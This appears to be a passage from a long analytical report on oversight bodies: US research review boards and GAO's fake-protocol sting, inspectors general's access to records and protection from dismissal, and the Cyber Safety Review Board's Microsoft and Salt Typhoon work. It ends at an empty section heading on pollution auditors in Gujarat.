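SACHRP (2023) replied to GAO in October that the best way to measure effectiveness, for now, was through existing inspections, accreditation and training. It admitted that these were "proxies for quality and effectiveness" and asked for more money, outside evaluation experts and new tools. The reply is partly circular, because GAO had complained that inspections measure compliance rather than protection. SACHRP itself noted that FDA inspectors are unlikely to cite a board for accepting too much risk for too little benefit.

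The committee also had a good argument against crude measures such as consistency between boards. Boards have to weigh respect for volunteers, their welfare and fairness in choosing them. These principles sometimes conflict, so two careful boards can reasonably reach different verdicts on the same protocol. Disagreement between boards is good evidence of error only if the protocol is plainly bad, as GAO's fake one was.

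In May 2026, GAO still listed all four of its recommendations as open, two of them partially addressed, although its newest entry was from June 2024. The FDA had made the most definite commitment, planning to inspect each independent board at least once every five years. It had found that these boards reviewed about half of the clinical research it regulated but made up less than 5% of the boards it had chosen to inspect. Inspecting every board, independent or not, that often would take more than 300 routine inspections a year, three times the current number. OHRP expected to need two to three years to work out which boards to inspect.

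Since then the government has cut the advisers and staff who were supposed to do this work. HHS terminated the advisory committee at the end of March 2025. Defino (2025) reported in *Klote's Termination Disrupts Major Efforts Launched to 'Fix' OHRP, the Common Rule* that OHRP's director, Molly Klote, lost her job that July after six months. The campaign group Public Citizen says the office has about 10 staff left, compared with about 40 at full strength.

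A single investigation can take up most of an oversight team's time. After a participant in a depression study at the New York State Psychiatric Institute died by suicide, OHRP investigated and found failures across the institution, including in how its ethics board reviewed proposals. OHRP's head of compliance estimated that the case took 60% to 70% of her team's time, according to a news report reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society.

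### Who pays, and who picks the board

Independent boards, which belong to no research institution and can be for-profit or nonprofit, make up only 2% of American boards. But GAO found that their share of experimental drug research rose from 25% in 2012 to 48% in 2021. The pandemic may have inflated the 2021 figure, because it shut down much university research. Two companies backed by private equity, WCG and Advarra, handled about 92% of the independent boards' share, or roughly 44% of all such research.

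Sponsors have innocent reasons to prefer independent boards. Many of these boards meet weekly or more often, and they pay their members, while university boards rely largely on volunteers with other jobs. Two independent boards told GAO that final approval took about three weeks, while two institutional boards said it took about 18 weeks.

But nearly every board has some reason to approve studies. A university board belongs to the institution that wants the grant. An independent board's parent company earns money from reviews, and its next contract may depend on the verdict even if the fee doesn't. Some of these companies also sell advice on trial design to the same sponsors. The best evidence that this kind of payment biases reviewers comes from an experiment with factory auditors rather than IRBs. The FDA found grounds for regulatory action in 7% of its inspections of independent boards,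 compared with 4% overall, but the comparison doesn't adjust for how many studies each board handles or how risky they are.

Individual members have conflicts too. In a 2015 survey of academic boards that GAO cites, a quarter of the members who reported conflicts of interest had voted on a study in which they had one, even though federal rules forbid it. The rules don't require boards to manage the conflicts of the organisation that runs them, but most of the boards GAO questioned had some safeguards. Several independent companies keep business staff off the board, and several institutions exclude the officials who raise research money. Experts told GAO there was no good evidence that such practices make decisions more ethical.

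The chance to try another board makes these incentives more dangerous. A sponsor needs only one approval. If each of *k* boards would approve a protocol with probability *a*, and they decided independently, the chance of at least one approval would be

1 − (1 − *a*)^*k*

If boards decided independently, a dubious protocol with a 20% chance of approval at any one board would have a 49% chance of approval from at least one of three. The true figure is probably lower because boards' judgements are correlated, and almost every board would object to a terrible plan. But a sponsor who knows the boards' reputations can go to the most lenient one first. GAO's fake company received two hostile reviews and one approval, which was all it needed. This shows that sponsors can shop for a board, but not that the practice is common.

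Trudo Lemmens, a law professor at the University of Toronto, proposed in *HHS also faulted in GAO investigation* that a regulator decide which boards may review which research, so that each would have clear authority over a region or a type of study. Sponsors could no longer choose a lenient board, but they also couldn't leave a slow or incompetent one.

### What boards do well, and whether they are liability cover

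The strongest case for prospective review is the kind of scandal that led to it. From 1932, the US Public Health Service observed hundreds of black men in Tuskegee, many of whom had syphilis. Penicillin was the standard treatment by 1943, but the researchers did not offer it to the men until the Associated Press exposed the study in 1972. Because the wrong was in the plan itself, an independent committee that reviewed the plan every year and had the power to stop the study could have ended it decades earlier without questioning witnesses.

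Boards also improve ordinary studies by asking for clearer consent forms or better evidence of safety. The two boards that resisted GAO's fake protocol asked questions that its inventors couldn't answer. Researchers presumably hold back other bad proposals because they expect a refusal, and no statistics count these. SACHRP thought that the worst abuses of earlier decades had become rarer, but it could not say how much of this was due to boards rather than to better-trained researchers or greater openness.

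Review boards were also not designed to investigate. Drug sponsors have a legal duty to monitor their trials, and the FDA and OHRP can inspect researchers directly. It is unfair to blame part-time volunteers for missing what a doctor concealed in a clinic, but it is a mistake to treat their approval as proof that somebody is monitoring the clinic.

The charge that IRBs are liability cover is most convincing when applied to the federal paperwork around them. HHS officials told Kutz that an assurance was no meaningful protection against unethical manipulation. Yet the director of OHRP acknowledged it could lend a company credibility, and one of the boards that rejected the fake company said the company's assurance number had done so. The filing could therefore reassure outsiders even though nobody had checked its contents.

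Institutions can also avoid some blame by using an outside board. From 2009, OHRP made clear that an institution would not be liable for an outside board's breaches of the federal research rules, and experts told GAO that this made institutions more willing to hand over their reviews. The protection does not depend on how well the board reads protocols. But the board takes on the responsibility, which gives it a reason to be careful.

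Nobody has measured how many problems review boards prevent, so the charge that they are liability cover is unproven. Judging by one protocol, Coast looks like liability cover, and the two boards that objected to the same protocol do not. The mock protocols that GAO suggested would be a good way to test the other boards. Evaluators could plant known flaws in realistic proposals, send them to a random sample of boards and count how many flaws each one caught. This would show how well boards review plans, but evaluators would still have to visit clinics to learn whether researchers follow the approved plans.

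## Access to information and the power to compel it

An institutional review board can't subpoena anyone, but a researcher who ignores its questions gets no approval. Two boards stopped a fake device company set up by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) this way. Most oversight bodies have no approval to withhold, because the conduct they check is already under way or finished. They see only what the law entitles them to see and what the organisation chooses to show them.

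### Four different powers

An overseer with "access to information" may have any of four powers. A right to ask lets it request files and ask questions, but the organisation may refuse. A right to receive obliges the organisation to hand over its records. A power to compel third parties lets it demand documents from outsiders such as contractors or banks. A power to compel testimony obliges people to answer questions, usually under oath.

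The right to receive records, the power to subpoena outside companies and the power to question people don't substitute for one another. Suppose an inspector general suspects that a hospital has falsified its waiting times. Her right to receive records gets her the hospital's spreadsheets, but she needs a subpoena for the logs of the company that runs the booking software. If a manager ordered the changes by telephone, there is no written order to obtain, and she has to question the people on the call.

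| Body | Ask | Receive | Compel third parties | Compel testimony | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector general | Yes | Yes, nearly all agency records | Yes, for documents | Mostly no | 5 U.S.C. § 406 |
| NTSB | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 49 U.S.C. §§ 1113 and 1134 |
| Institutional review board | Yes | No, but it can refuse or withdraw approval | No | No | Federal regulations (45 CFR 46 and 21 CFR 56) |
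| Ethics council | If the company agrees | If the company agrees | No | No | None; the company's own terms |
| Cyber Safety Review Board (2022–2025) | Yes | No | No | No | Executive Order 14028 |

An inspector general's right to receive records is weaker than the table suggests. She cannot subpoena the agency she oversees, because her subpoena power does not extend to federal agencies. If the agency refuses to hand over records, she can complain to its head and to Congress, but executive branch lawyers decide what the law requires. At the Department of Justice, this arrangement led to a six-year dispute.

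### The dispute over "all records"

The Inspector General Act of 1978 gave inspectors general access to "all records" of their agencies. Horowitz, the Justice Department's inspector general, testified in *Inspector General Access to All Records Needed For Independent Oversight* (2015) that the department had never questioned this before 2010. His office had seen some of the department's most sensitive files, including those on the September 11 attacks and on Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for Moscow. In 2010 and 2011, FBI lawyers argued that other laws barred the bureau from handing over grand jury, wiretap and credit records. They also listed about ten other categories where they thought access was in doubt, such as medical records and communications with lawyers.

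The objections held up reviews of the FBI's demands for records without a court order, of information-sharing before the Boston Marathon bombing, of sexual misconduct allegations, and of Operation Fast and Furious, a botched attempt to trace smuggled guns. Horowitz eventually got the records in every case, but sometimes months late, and usually only after appealing personally to the head of the bureau concerned, the attorney general or the deputy attorney general. The department also adopted a procedure under which the attorney general or the deputy could approve the release of grand jury, wiretap and credit records only after finding that the review would help them manage the department. In principle, an attorney general could have blocked an unwelcome inquiry by deciding that it would not help.

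Congress first tried to settle the matter through the budget, with a December 2014 provision that barred the department from spending money to deny its inspector general timely access. The FBI kept to its position, and Horowitz reported four failures to provide records on time, two of them in investigations of retaliation against FBI whistleblowers.

In a July 2015 opinion, the department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, largely sided with the FBI. It found nothing in the 1978 Act or the budget provision clear enough to override the specific secrecy laws. This argument is respectable, since grand jury secrecy protects witnesses and people whom prosecutors never charge, and Congress doesn't usually repeal such protections with a general phrase. But secrecy alone can't explain the decision, because the department already let another internal office,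 which investigates misconduct by its lawyers, see grand jury files. The opinion justified the difference by saying that the lawyers in that office could in principle also conduct prosecutions, though Horowitz knew of none who had.

The opinion also threatened other inspectors general, because early research had found more than 1,000 laws that restrict disclosure. The Commerce Department had already withheld records from its inspector general on similar grounds, and he could not complete the audit.

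Congress passed a stronger budget provision at the end of 2015. The following April, the Department of Justice (2016) concluded that it "may (and must) disregard" the three secrecy laws when its inspector general asked for records, but only until the fiscal year ended. The Inspector General Empowerment Act of 2016 made the change permanent for all inspectors general. Its wording, which the Department of Justice quotes in a note to its 2015 opinion, grants timely access to all records "notwithstanding any other provision of law". The only exception is a statute that expressly mentions inspectors general and limits their access, so a secrecy law that doesn't mention them can no longer keep them out. The Act also exempted them from restrictions on matching databases, the Congressional Research Service notes, so they can more easily compare records such as benefit payments and deaths.

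The dispute is only a case study, but the same office requested the same kinds of records under the same statute before and after 2010. The delays followed a change in how the lawyers read the law. This is good evidence that a right to records is much less useful if the overseen organisation decides what that right covers. It is weaker evidence that restricted access hides problems permanently, since Horowitz eventually got his records and only the Commerce audit failed outright.

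It also matters whose lawyers advise the overseer. When POGO surveyed inspectors general around 2008 for its report *Inspectors General*, some had no lawyer of their own and might have had to consult the agency's general counsel, whose job is to protect the agency. Congress gave inspectors general access to independent lawyers in 2008.

### A severe report without a subpoena

The Cyber Safety Review Board is the best evidence that an overseer can work without the power to compel information. President Biden created it by executive order in 2021 to study major computer intrusions, and modeled it on the NTSB. An executive order can't grant subpoena power or allocate money, as ProPublica points out, so the board could only ask for information. It had 15 volunteer members, eight from government agencies and seven from the private sector, and no full-time staff.

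In May and June 2023, hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge credentials and read the e-mail of more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, at 22 organisations. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred" and that Microsoft's security culture needed an overhaul.

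The report also revealed that Microsoft had left its customers with an explanation it knew was inaccurate. In September 2023, the company had published a blog post giving a likely explanation of how the hackers got the key. It admitted to the board in November that the post was inaccurate, but did not correct it until the following March, after the board had repeatedly asked about it. Microsoft still did not know how the hackers had obtained the key.

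The board thanked Microsoft for its "full cooperation" and believed the company had answered every question as well as it could. This may well be true, but a board that can't demand files has little means of checking. It can judge the answers it gets but may never hear of a document that nobody mentioned.

Microsoft had several likely reasons to cooperate. The State Department had itself detected the intrusion, using access logs it paid extra for, so Microsoft could hardly deny that it happened. The government was also an important customer. The board interviewed other large cloud companies, some of which had security controls that Microsoft lacked. If Microsoft had stayed silent, the board would have heard only from these competitors.

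A public refusal would also have been embarrassing. In *DHS Under Secretary Robert Silvers on the CSRB's Report* (Pell, Silvers and Patja, 2024), Robert Silvers, the board's chair, described a plan to use this pressure deliberately. The government would assess cloud companies' security every year. Companies could decline to take part, but the government would publish any refusal.

The board's first review, of a flaw in the widely used Log4j software, had been easier still. Miller (2024) explained in *The Cyber Safety Review Board*, testimony for a technology trade association, that few of the affected organisations faced investigation over their role. Some companies that wanted to help had trouble reaching the board. But Miller warned that legal risks were growing. In October 2023, the Securities and Exchange Commission had sued the software company SolarWinds and its head of security over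 their handling of cyber risks.

A simple model shows why liability matters. Let C be what a company loses if people see it refuse a request for a document, and L the extra liability it expects if it hands the document over. It will volunteer the document if

C > L

Most companies in the Log4j review faced almost no legal costs from handing over documents. Microsoft faced larger ones, but it also had more to lose by refusing. If a document would cost a company $40 million in lawsuits, while refusing would cost it $10 million in lost contracts and bad publicity, the company will refuse. An overseer can then add a legal penalty for refusing, or Congress can reduce the legal costs by keeping the document out of court. Voluntary cooperation is weakest when nobody outside the company knows that the document exists, because the company then loses nothing by leaving it out.

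The Cyber Safety Review Board was investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese intrusion into American telephone networks, when President Trump disbanded it on January 21, 2025. Rosenzweig (2026), in *Quo iisti CSRB?*, complains that no independent review of the attack ever appeared. Nobody knows how far the telephone companies would have cooperated with the board. When Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, asked for the security assessments that the firm Mandiant had carried out for AT&T and Verizon, both companies refused to release them, even though they cited the assessments as proof that their networks were safe, according to the committee's *Cantwell Seeks Digital Forensics Expert's Assessments of AT&T and Verizon Network Security*. In February 2026 she was still complaining that they had "chosen not to cooperate", according to Nextgov/FCW's *Senator says AT&T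 and Verizon blocked release of Salt Typhoon security reports* (2026).

Fear of lawsuits is a plausible reason, though the companies may also have worried about showing hackers where their networks were weak. A senator seeking documents for a political inquiry also differs from a board of security experts. Still, the companies used the assessments as liability cover, because they got credit for having a review without letting anyone check the findings.

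### Tips from insiders

An overseer can also learn about problems from people who work for the overseen organisation. In the detection chain, a tip mainly helps by prompting someone to look, and it may also explain the significance of a document that otherwise seems dull. Tips work best when the overseer can also compel access. An overseer who can only ask may have to request the exact memo an employee described, and so reveal who talked, while a demand for every file on the project reveals less about the source.

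The best-known figures come from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' 2024 *Report to the Nations*, which covered 1,921 cases of fraud by people against their own employers. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, and just over half of the tips came from employees, so employees' tips exposed a little over a fifth of the frauds. However, the report covered only cases that examiners had investigated, and the employer was usually the victim and glad to learn of the fraud.

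Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, looked at alleged frauds by large American companies themselves. Employees exposed 17% of them, more than auditors or the securities regulator did. In health care the share was 41%, against 14% in other industries. One likely reason is that an employee who exposes fraud against a government health programme can claim part of the money recovered. Health care fraud may also be easier for staff to see, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the reward alone. Neither study can count undetected wrongdoing, so the share of all problems that a tip would expose is unknown.

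Most potential informants have more to lose than to gain by coming forward. Title 5 forbids inspectors general to reveal the identity of an employee who complains, unless the employee agrees or the investigation makes disclosure unavoidable. It also bars reprisals against employees who report in good faith. Confidentiality offers less protection in a team of four, where the details of a complaint may reveal who made it, so protection from retaliation has to work even after the employee has been identified.

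Disputes over records can weaken whistleblower protection. The FBI was slow to produce files in two investigations of retaliation against its own whistleblowers, where delay is most likely to discourage future whistleblowers. Horowitz also feared that after the 2015 opinion, employees would hesitate to give his office documents because the department might later call the disclosure improper and punish them.

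### Whether compelled access is necessary

The argument for compulsion is that voluntary cooperation is selective. Organisations readily hand over what is harmless or already public, but often withhold the documents an overseer most needs. Compulsion makes concealment riskier, though still possible, and concealment usually requires the help of employees who might talk. At a Senate hearing before the Microsoft report came out, the security executive Tarah Wheeler said the real answers were "about three layers deeper" than what she believed the board was getting. She recalled a lawyer telling her to shut up while she was trying to contain an incident. *The Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024), the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's record of the hearing, contains no example of a company that had refused the board, so her claim rests on experience elsewhere.

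Overseers often leave their powers unused, as critics of compulsion can point out. Federal rules let an institutional review board observe how researchers obtain consent, yet most of the independent boards that GAO questioned made no routine visits. But a rarely used power may still have an effect, because people comply when they expect a subpoena. The NTSB gets much of its technical information from companies that take part in its inquiries, and they know that it could compel them to provide it.

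But powers of access don't help if nobody opens an inquiry. The White House had ordered the Cyber Safety Review Board to begin with the 2020 hack of SolarWinds, in which Russian intruders also exploited a flaw in a Microsoft product. Homeland Security officials gave the board other subjects, saying others had already studied the attack closely. ProPublica later found a whistleblower who said Microsoft had known about the flaw and refused to fix it. Nobody had interviewed him for any of the official reports on the hack. He was willing to talk, so the board could have interviewed him without a subpoena. Some experts think a proper review could have helped prevent the 2023 intrusion. The department denies this.

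Miller argued that the board would learn more through cooperation than compulsion, because subpoenas would make adversaries of companies that now share information freely. He wanted Congress to first try limiting the companies' liability or keeping the board's findings out of court. He also thought the power might be redundant, because a 2022 law already required companies to report certain incidents and let the government subpoena those that didn't. Trey Herr, a researcher at the Atlantic Council, replied at the same hearing that incident reports were like the labels on a folder's tabs, and that the board needed what was inside. He added that the NTSB's subpoenas are not tied to punishment.

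Herr's argument is stronger, because Congress can make it riskier to refuse and safer to disclose at the same time. A bill that Senator Ed Markey introduced in September 2026 would do roughly this for hacks by AI agents. Investigators under the bill could subpoena witnesses but would not assign fault or liability (Johnson, 2026, *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*). Companies could still face lawsuits based on other evidence, so the bill would reduce L without removing it.

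Miller was right, however, that the existing board should not have subpoena power. Its members included executives whose companies competed with those it might investigate. Wheeler, who wanted an independent board to have subpoena power, agreed that this one should not. The Biden administration had proposed that only federal members could vote to issue a subpoena, and only for information that the board couldn't get voluntarily, according to CISA's *Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024). Miller doubted that these limits would dispel the suspicion of bias.

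Access also achieves little without expertise. Coast IRB had the papers on GAO's fake device and approved it anyway. The Cyber Safety Review Board had weak powers, but its members knew which questions to ask a cloud company. Suppose one overseer obtains 90% of the evidence but recognises only 10% of the problems in it, while another obtains 40% and recognises 80%. The first completes these two steps of the detection chain 9% of the time and the second 32%, so an expert who can only request evidence may do better than a novice who can compel it. If the expert could also obtain 90% of the evidence, the figure would rise to 72%.

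## Protection from dismissal and the record of inspectors general

An overseer who has the records and understands them may still keep quiet if she would lose her job for reporting what they show. The usual remedy is "independence", but the word covers several separate protections, and a law can grant some and omit others. They concern who appoints the overseer, who may dismiss her and whether they can do so at will or only "for cause" (usually neglect or misconduct), whether her term is fixed, and who chooses her temporary replacement when she leaves. One weak rule can undo the rest. A seven-year term gives little protection if the president can end it at will, and a ban on arbitrary dismissal stops helping once the overseer retires and the agency's head replaces her with a friend.

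### An insider who also answers to Congress

The Inspector General Act of 1978 puts an inspector general under the "general supervision" of her agency's head, but in most agencies the head may not stop her from starting or finishing an audit or investigation. The law requires the president to choose nominees for their integrity and their ability in fields such as auditing and law, without regard to party.

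The Act has never limited the reasons for which a president may dismiss an inspector general, but since 1978 it has required him to give Congress his reasons. A 2008 amendment required him to do so 30 days in advance. In 2022, Congress began requiring "detailed and case-specific reasons" in response to President Trump's dismissal of two inspectors general in 2020, according to The Washington Times (2025). Agency heads must give similar notice before they dismiss the inspectors general they appoint. Few inspectors general have a fixed term, but the Postal Service's serves for seven years and can be removed only for cause.

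The notice rule gives Congress a month to object, hold a hearing or threaten the president's other business, but it works only if Congress wants to act.

### Temporary overseers and the Edwards case

In 2012, the Secret Service, part of the Department of Homeland Security, faced a scandal over prostitution on a trip to Cartagena, Colombia. Charles Edwards was the department's acting inspector general and was seeking nomination to the permanent post. Hudak and Wallack (2016), in *Political appointees as barriers to government efficiency and effectiveness*, recount that whistleblowers accused him of ordering them to remove damaging information about the Service and evidence that implicated White House staff.

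In April 2014, a Senate subcommittee reported that Edwards had edited or delayed reports to accommodate department officials, some of whom were his friends. He had not stepped aside from matters involving his wife's employment, and he had sought legal advice from the department's general counsel although his office had its own. The subcommittee found "low morale, fear, and general dissatisfaction" with his leadership in the office.

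An acting inspector general who wants the permanent job needs the goodwill of the administration he is investigating. If the whistleblowers were right, Edwards's staff completed the first three steps of the detection chain and he blocked the last. But his acting status can't explain everything he did, because a permanent inspector general could also have had friends in the department and a wife who worked there. Many acting inspectors general presumably do the job properly and so don't become the subject of Senate subcommittee reports. The case shows that the temptation is real, but not how often acting inspectors general give in to it.

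In 2022, Congress required that an acting inspector general normally come from an inspector general's office. This keeps out the agency's own managers, but it would not have stopped the appointment of Edwards, who was already deputy inspector general.

### Political appointees and money recovered

Hudak and Wallack, of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, tested whether political influence makes inspectors general less effective more generally. For each office and year between 2004 and 2014, they calculated

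return = (money from audits + money from investigations) ÷ office's budget

The study counted money the agency had actually recovered where that figure could be found, and otherwise the amount its managers had agreed to. It rarely used the auditors' first estimate, so its measure is firmer than the savings inspectors general usually advertise. Average returns across 19 offices ranged from $39.80 per dollar at the Social Security Administration to $0.80 at Homeland Security.

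They then compared these returns with three measures of how politicized the overseen agency was: the ratio of political appointees to career managers, the number of appointees, and the number confirmed by the Senate. Returns were lower where each measure was higher, and the link was strongest for Senate-confirmed appointees, who tend to be closest to the president.

When Hudak and Wallack divided the offices by number of staff, the negative correlation between Senate-confirmed appointees and returns was stronger in large offices (−0.40) than in small ones (−0.22). They had expected the opposite, because appointees would need to sway fewer people in a small office. The results matched their expectation when they measured staff relative to the size of the agency. The negative link was then more than four times as strong in understaffed offices as in well-staffed ones.

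Relative size is the more sensible measure, since ten auditors can't watch an agency of 15,000 people as closely as 900 can. But Hudak and Wallack turned to it after their first split failed, which makes a chance result more likely. Their published averages imply that only five or six of the 19 offices had above-average staffing, so one unusual office could change the comparison. "Four times" also refers to the strength of a correlation, so it doesn't mean that appointees cost understaffed offices four times as much money. Even the correlation of −0.40 would account for only about 16% of the variation in returns.

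Differences in the agencies' work may explain much of the pattern. Social Security pays out benefits, so its auditors can find and recover overpayments, and it has few political appointees. The State Department has many appointees and conducts diplomacy, which rarely yields money to recover. Hudak and Wallack's simple correlations don't adjust for these differences. Some agencies also don't fit the pattern. The Department of Housing and Urban Development ranked third of the 19 both for its ratio of appointees and for its inspector general's returns, while the inspector general for tax administration oversaw the least politicised agency and returned only $1.80 per dollar.

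The outcome measure may also miss the worst political interference. For example, a report on Secret Service agents and prostitutes recovers no money, so suppressing it would not change the measured return. These correlations could understate or overstate the harm.

All 19 inspectors general in the study were presidential nominees whom the president could dismiss on the same terms, so comparing them can't show what stronger protection would have done. The study offers weak evidence that politics and thin staffing hurt inspectors general, but it offers almost no evidence about the effects of tenure.

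### The dismissals of January 2025

On January 24, 2025, in the first week of his second term, President Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general without giving Congress the 30 days' notice or the case-specific reasons that the law requires. AccessWDUN (2025) reports that the eight who later sued had received identical two-sentence e-mails citing "changing priorities", and that only two cabinet agencies kept their inspectors general. The dismissed officials then lost access to their agencies' buildings and networks. Government Executive (2025) reports that the White House called them "rogue, partisan bureaucrats".

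The president dismissed an eighteenth inspector general in February. This inspector general, at the US Agency for International Development, had reported the day before on the harm done by the administration's funding freeze and mass firings at the agency. Eichenthal, Lang and Feldman (2026) call the dismissal retaliation in *The Case for More Independent and Effective Inspectors General*. The timing supports them, though the president had just dismissed 17 others and might have dismissed this one anyway.

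Eight of the 17 fired inspectors general sued. The Justice Department argued that the president could remove them "at any time and with no preconditions" because the Act states the notice rule and the removal power in separate sentences, according to AM 920 The Answer's *Federal judge refuses to reinstate eight former inspectors general fired by Trump*. Judge Ana Reyes disagreed in September 2025, writing that it was "obvious" that the president had violated the Act, according to Spector.

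The judge still refused to reinstate the inspectors general. Courts grant that remedy only for harm that money can't repair, and the president could have given notice and dismissed all eight again a month later. She also put off their claim for back pay until the Supreme Court had ruled on the president's removal powers. *Storch v. Hegseth*, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of the case and its docket, shows that in July 2026 she was setting a timetable for motions to decide the case without a trial.

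The ruling shows that a notice rule gives inspectors general little protection if Congress doesn't defend it. If the plaintiffs eventually win only pay for the notice period they were denied, the president will have broken the law at a cost of about a month's salary per plaintiff.

By late September 2025, the president had nominated inspectors general for five of the plaintiffs' former agencies, but the Senate had confirmed only one, at Veterans Affairs, according to CBS News. Until the other agencies had permanent inspectors general, anyone running those offices who hoped for the permanent job had the same reason as Edwards to please the administration.

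The inspectors general have produced less since the dismissals. Katz and Alms counted fewer audits and investigative reports at the cabinet departments, which is the most direct evidence. Claimed savings across the government also fell by about 8% between fiscal 2024 and fiscal 2025, but swings of that size are common, and fiscal 2025 began almost four months before the dismissals. Budget and staff cuts may also have contributed, so nobody can yet tell how much of the decline the dismissals caused. Comparing the offices whose inspectors general were dismissed with those whose leaders stayed, after adjusting for budget cuts, would be a better test. That comparison would still understate the effect if the inspectors general who kept their jobs also became more cautious.

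### What the Supreme Court has left to Congress

The Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) makes the obvious remedy, a law allowing dismissal only for cause, much harder. In March 2025, the president dismissed Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, without alleging any of the causes the law required. The justices voted six to three to uphold the dismissal and overrule *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that had protected such commissioners.

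The majority argued that the Constitution gives "the executive Power" to one president, so officials who carry out the laws use his power, and he can answer for them to voters only if he can dismiss them. The commission makes binding rules, decides cases and sues companies for civil penalties, all of which the majority regards as executive work. The three dissenters replied that the Constitution has no clause on removal, and that the ruling unsettles more than a century of practice.

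The Inspector General Act already lets the president dismiss inspectors general for any reason, so *Slaughter* leaves its removal rule in place, but the ruling could affect whether Congress can protect them in future. The majority left the limits of executive power undefined and noted that earlier cases had distinguished the power to sue from powers "of an investigative and informative nature" that assist Congress. Inspectors general mostly investigate and inform, so a lawyer could argue that Congress may protect them from dismissal. That argument has a serious weakness, because the Court also held that the president must be able to dismiss anyone within his "general administrative control", and an inspector general works inside an executive agency under its head.

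An investigator who works for Congress would have a much stronger claim to protection from dismissal. The head of GAO, for example, serves a 15-year term, and only Congress can remove him. Members of the National Transportation Safety Board fall in between. Their statute has a for-cause rule much like the one the Court struck down, but their work is mostly investigation.

Whether Congress can still limit the removal of officials appointed by department heads is another open question, as Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains. Older cases let Congress do so for some of these "inferior officers". Furman (2026) considered the question in *Comey v. United States Department of Justice*. Maurene Comey, a federal prosecutor whom the Justice Department had dismissed without stating a cause, argued that civil service law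 protected her. Judge Furman ruled in October that such dismissals were unlawful. Wagner (2026), in the magazine Government Executive, quotes his warning that the administration's view would "unsettle the very equilibrium of this nation's constitutional system". Higher courts may disagree with this trial court decision.

If it survives, Congress may still be able to protect the inspectors general whom agency heads appoint, about half of the total, from arbitrary dismissal. But these inspectors general oversee agencies run by the people who appoint them. Congress could avoid this conflict of interest by having courts make the appointments, which the Constitution allows for inferior officers, though judges might not welcome the task.

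On the same day as *Slaughter*, the Court upheld for-cause protection for the governors of the Federal Reserve because of the Fed's unusual history. The governor in that case, *Trump v. Cook*, had not been allowed to argue her side, according to the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*. A hearing is useful when the president must prove a cause. To dismiss an inspector general, the president must notify Congress but doesn't have to prove a cause, so a court that enforces the procedure may only delay the dismissal.

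### Custom, tenure and the value of an insider

For decades, custom protected inspectors general from dismissal, although no rule required cause to remove them. Their council's handbook for presidential transitions, which Eichenthal and colleagues quote, records that they have historically stayed in office when administrations change. But the custom is newer than the Act. Ronald Reagan dismissed all the inspectors general he inherited in 1981, though he later brought some back, so Eichenthal and colleagues go too far in calling the 2025 dismissals "unprecedented".

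Presidents of both parties then kept inspectors general who embarrassed them, but this custom depended on presidents expecting trouble from Congress if they broke it. Eichenthal and colleagues think the bipartisan support behind it has collapsed. The custom is therefore weak evidence that legal tenure is unnecessary. The law's own effect is also hard to measure, because presidents seldom tested it in those years.

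A stronger objection to tenure is that it protects bad overseers as well as good ones. Under a for-cause rule, the president could dismiss an inspector general who buried reports, but perhaps not one who was merely timid or slow. The majority in *Slaughter* makes the related argument that when officials answer to a president and use power badly, the people "know whom to blame". But an administration has little reason to dismiss a timid inspector general, since she causes it no trouble. Edwards had no tenure, and it was whistleblowers and senators who exposed him. A fixed, non-renewable term is a better answer to mediocrity, because it ends without anyone having to prove fault.

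Some would go further and move the overseer out of the agency, but an insider knows which office keeps the real figures, and employees may find her easier to approach. An agency head may also accept criticism more readily from someone who understands the work. No study cited here compares insiders with outsiders directly. Edwards shows the danger of being too close to an agency, but many inspectors general have reported resistance despite working inside one. In August 2014, 47 of the 72 signed a letter to Congress complaining that agencies were obstructing their access to documents.

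### Proposals for reform

Eichenthal and colleagues, one of whom is New York State's inspector general, published their proposals in May 2026, a month before *Slaughter*. They argue from principle and experience and do not test whether offices with these protections find more problems. Their main proposals on tenure now have different prospects at the federal level.

| Proposal | Problem it addresses | Prospects after *Slaughter* |
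|---|---|---|
| Fixed terms that don't overlap with the appointing official's | Each new leader installs an ally | Probably lawful if the president can end the term early |
| Dismissal only for cause, with notice to the legislature | Arbitrary dismissal | Doubtful for presidential nominees; unsettled for agency heads' appointees |
| Legal protection from retaliatory dismissal | Punishment for a particular report | Doubtful for the same reason |
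| A confirmed deputy who takes over if a vacancy lasts | A compliant temporary replacement | Congress can require confirmation, but the president might dismiss the deputy too |

*Proposals from Eichenthal and colleagues, set against the limits that the Supreme Court has placed on Congress.*

States and cities have more freedom to protect inspectors general from dismissal, because the federal Constitution's rules on presidential power don't bind governors and mayors. More than 170 state and local offices resemble the federal ones, and many could adopt for-cause protection now if their own constitutions allow it.

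For federal inspectors general, a Senate-confirmed deputy looks like the most promising safeguard. A president gains less from dismissing an inspector general if a deputy he did not choose may publish the same report. He could dismiss the deputy too, but would have to do so openly and explain a second removal. The main drawback is that the Senate confirms nominees slowly. Doubling the number of posts that need confirmation could leave many deputy posts vacant too, and the president would then again choose a temporary replacement.

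## Who pays the overseer and who chooses it

Dismissing an overseer attracts attention, but someone who controls her budget can weaken her year after year without dismissing her. A company that hires its own auditor can hire a different one next time. Reformers often respond by asking for "independent funding", which combines three questions: how much money the overseer has, who controls it, and whether the overseen organisation chooses its overseer. An arrangement can do well on one of these and badly on another. A court may make a company pay for a monitor the company did not choose, and a legislature may choose an overseer carefully and then give her almost no money.

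### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

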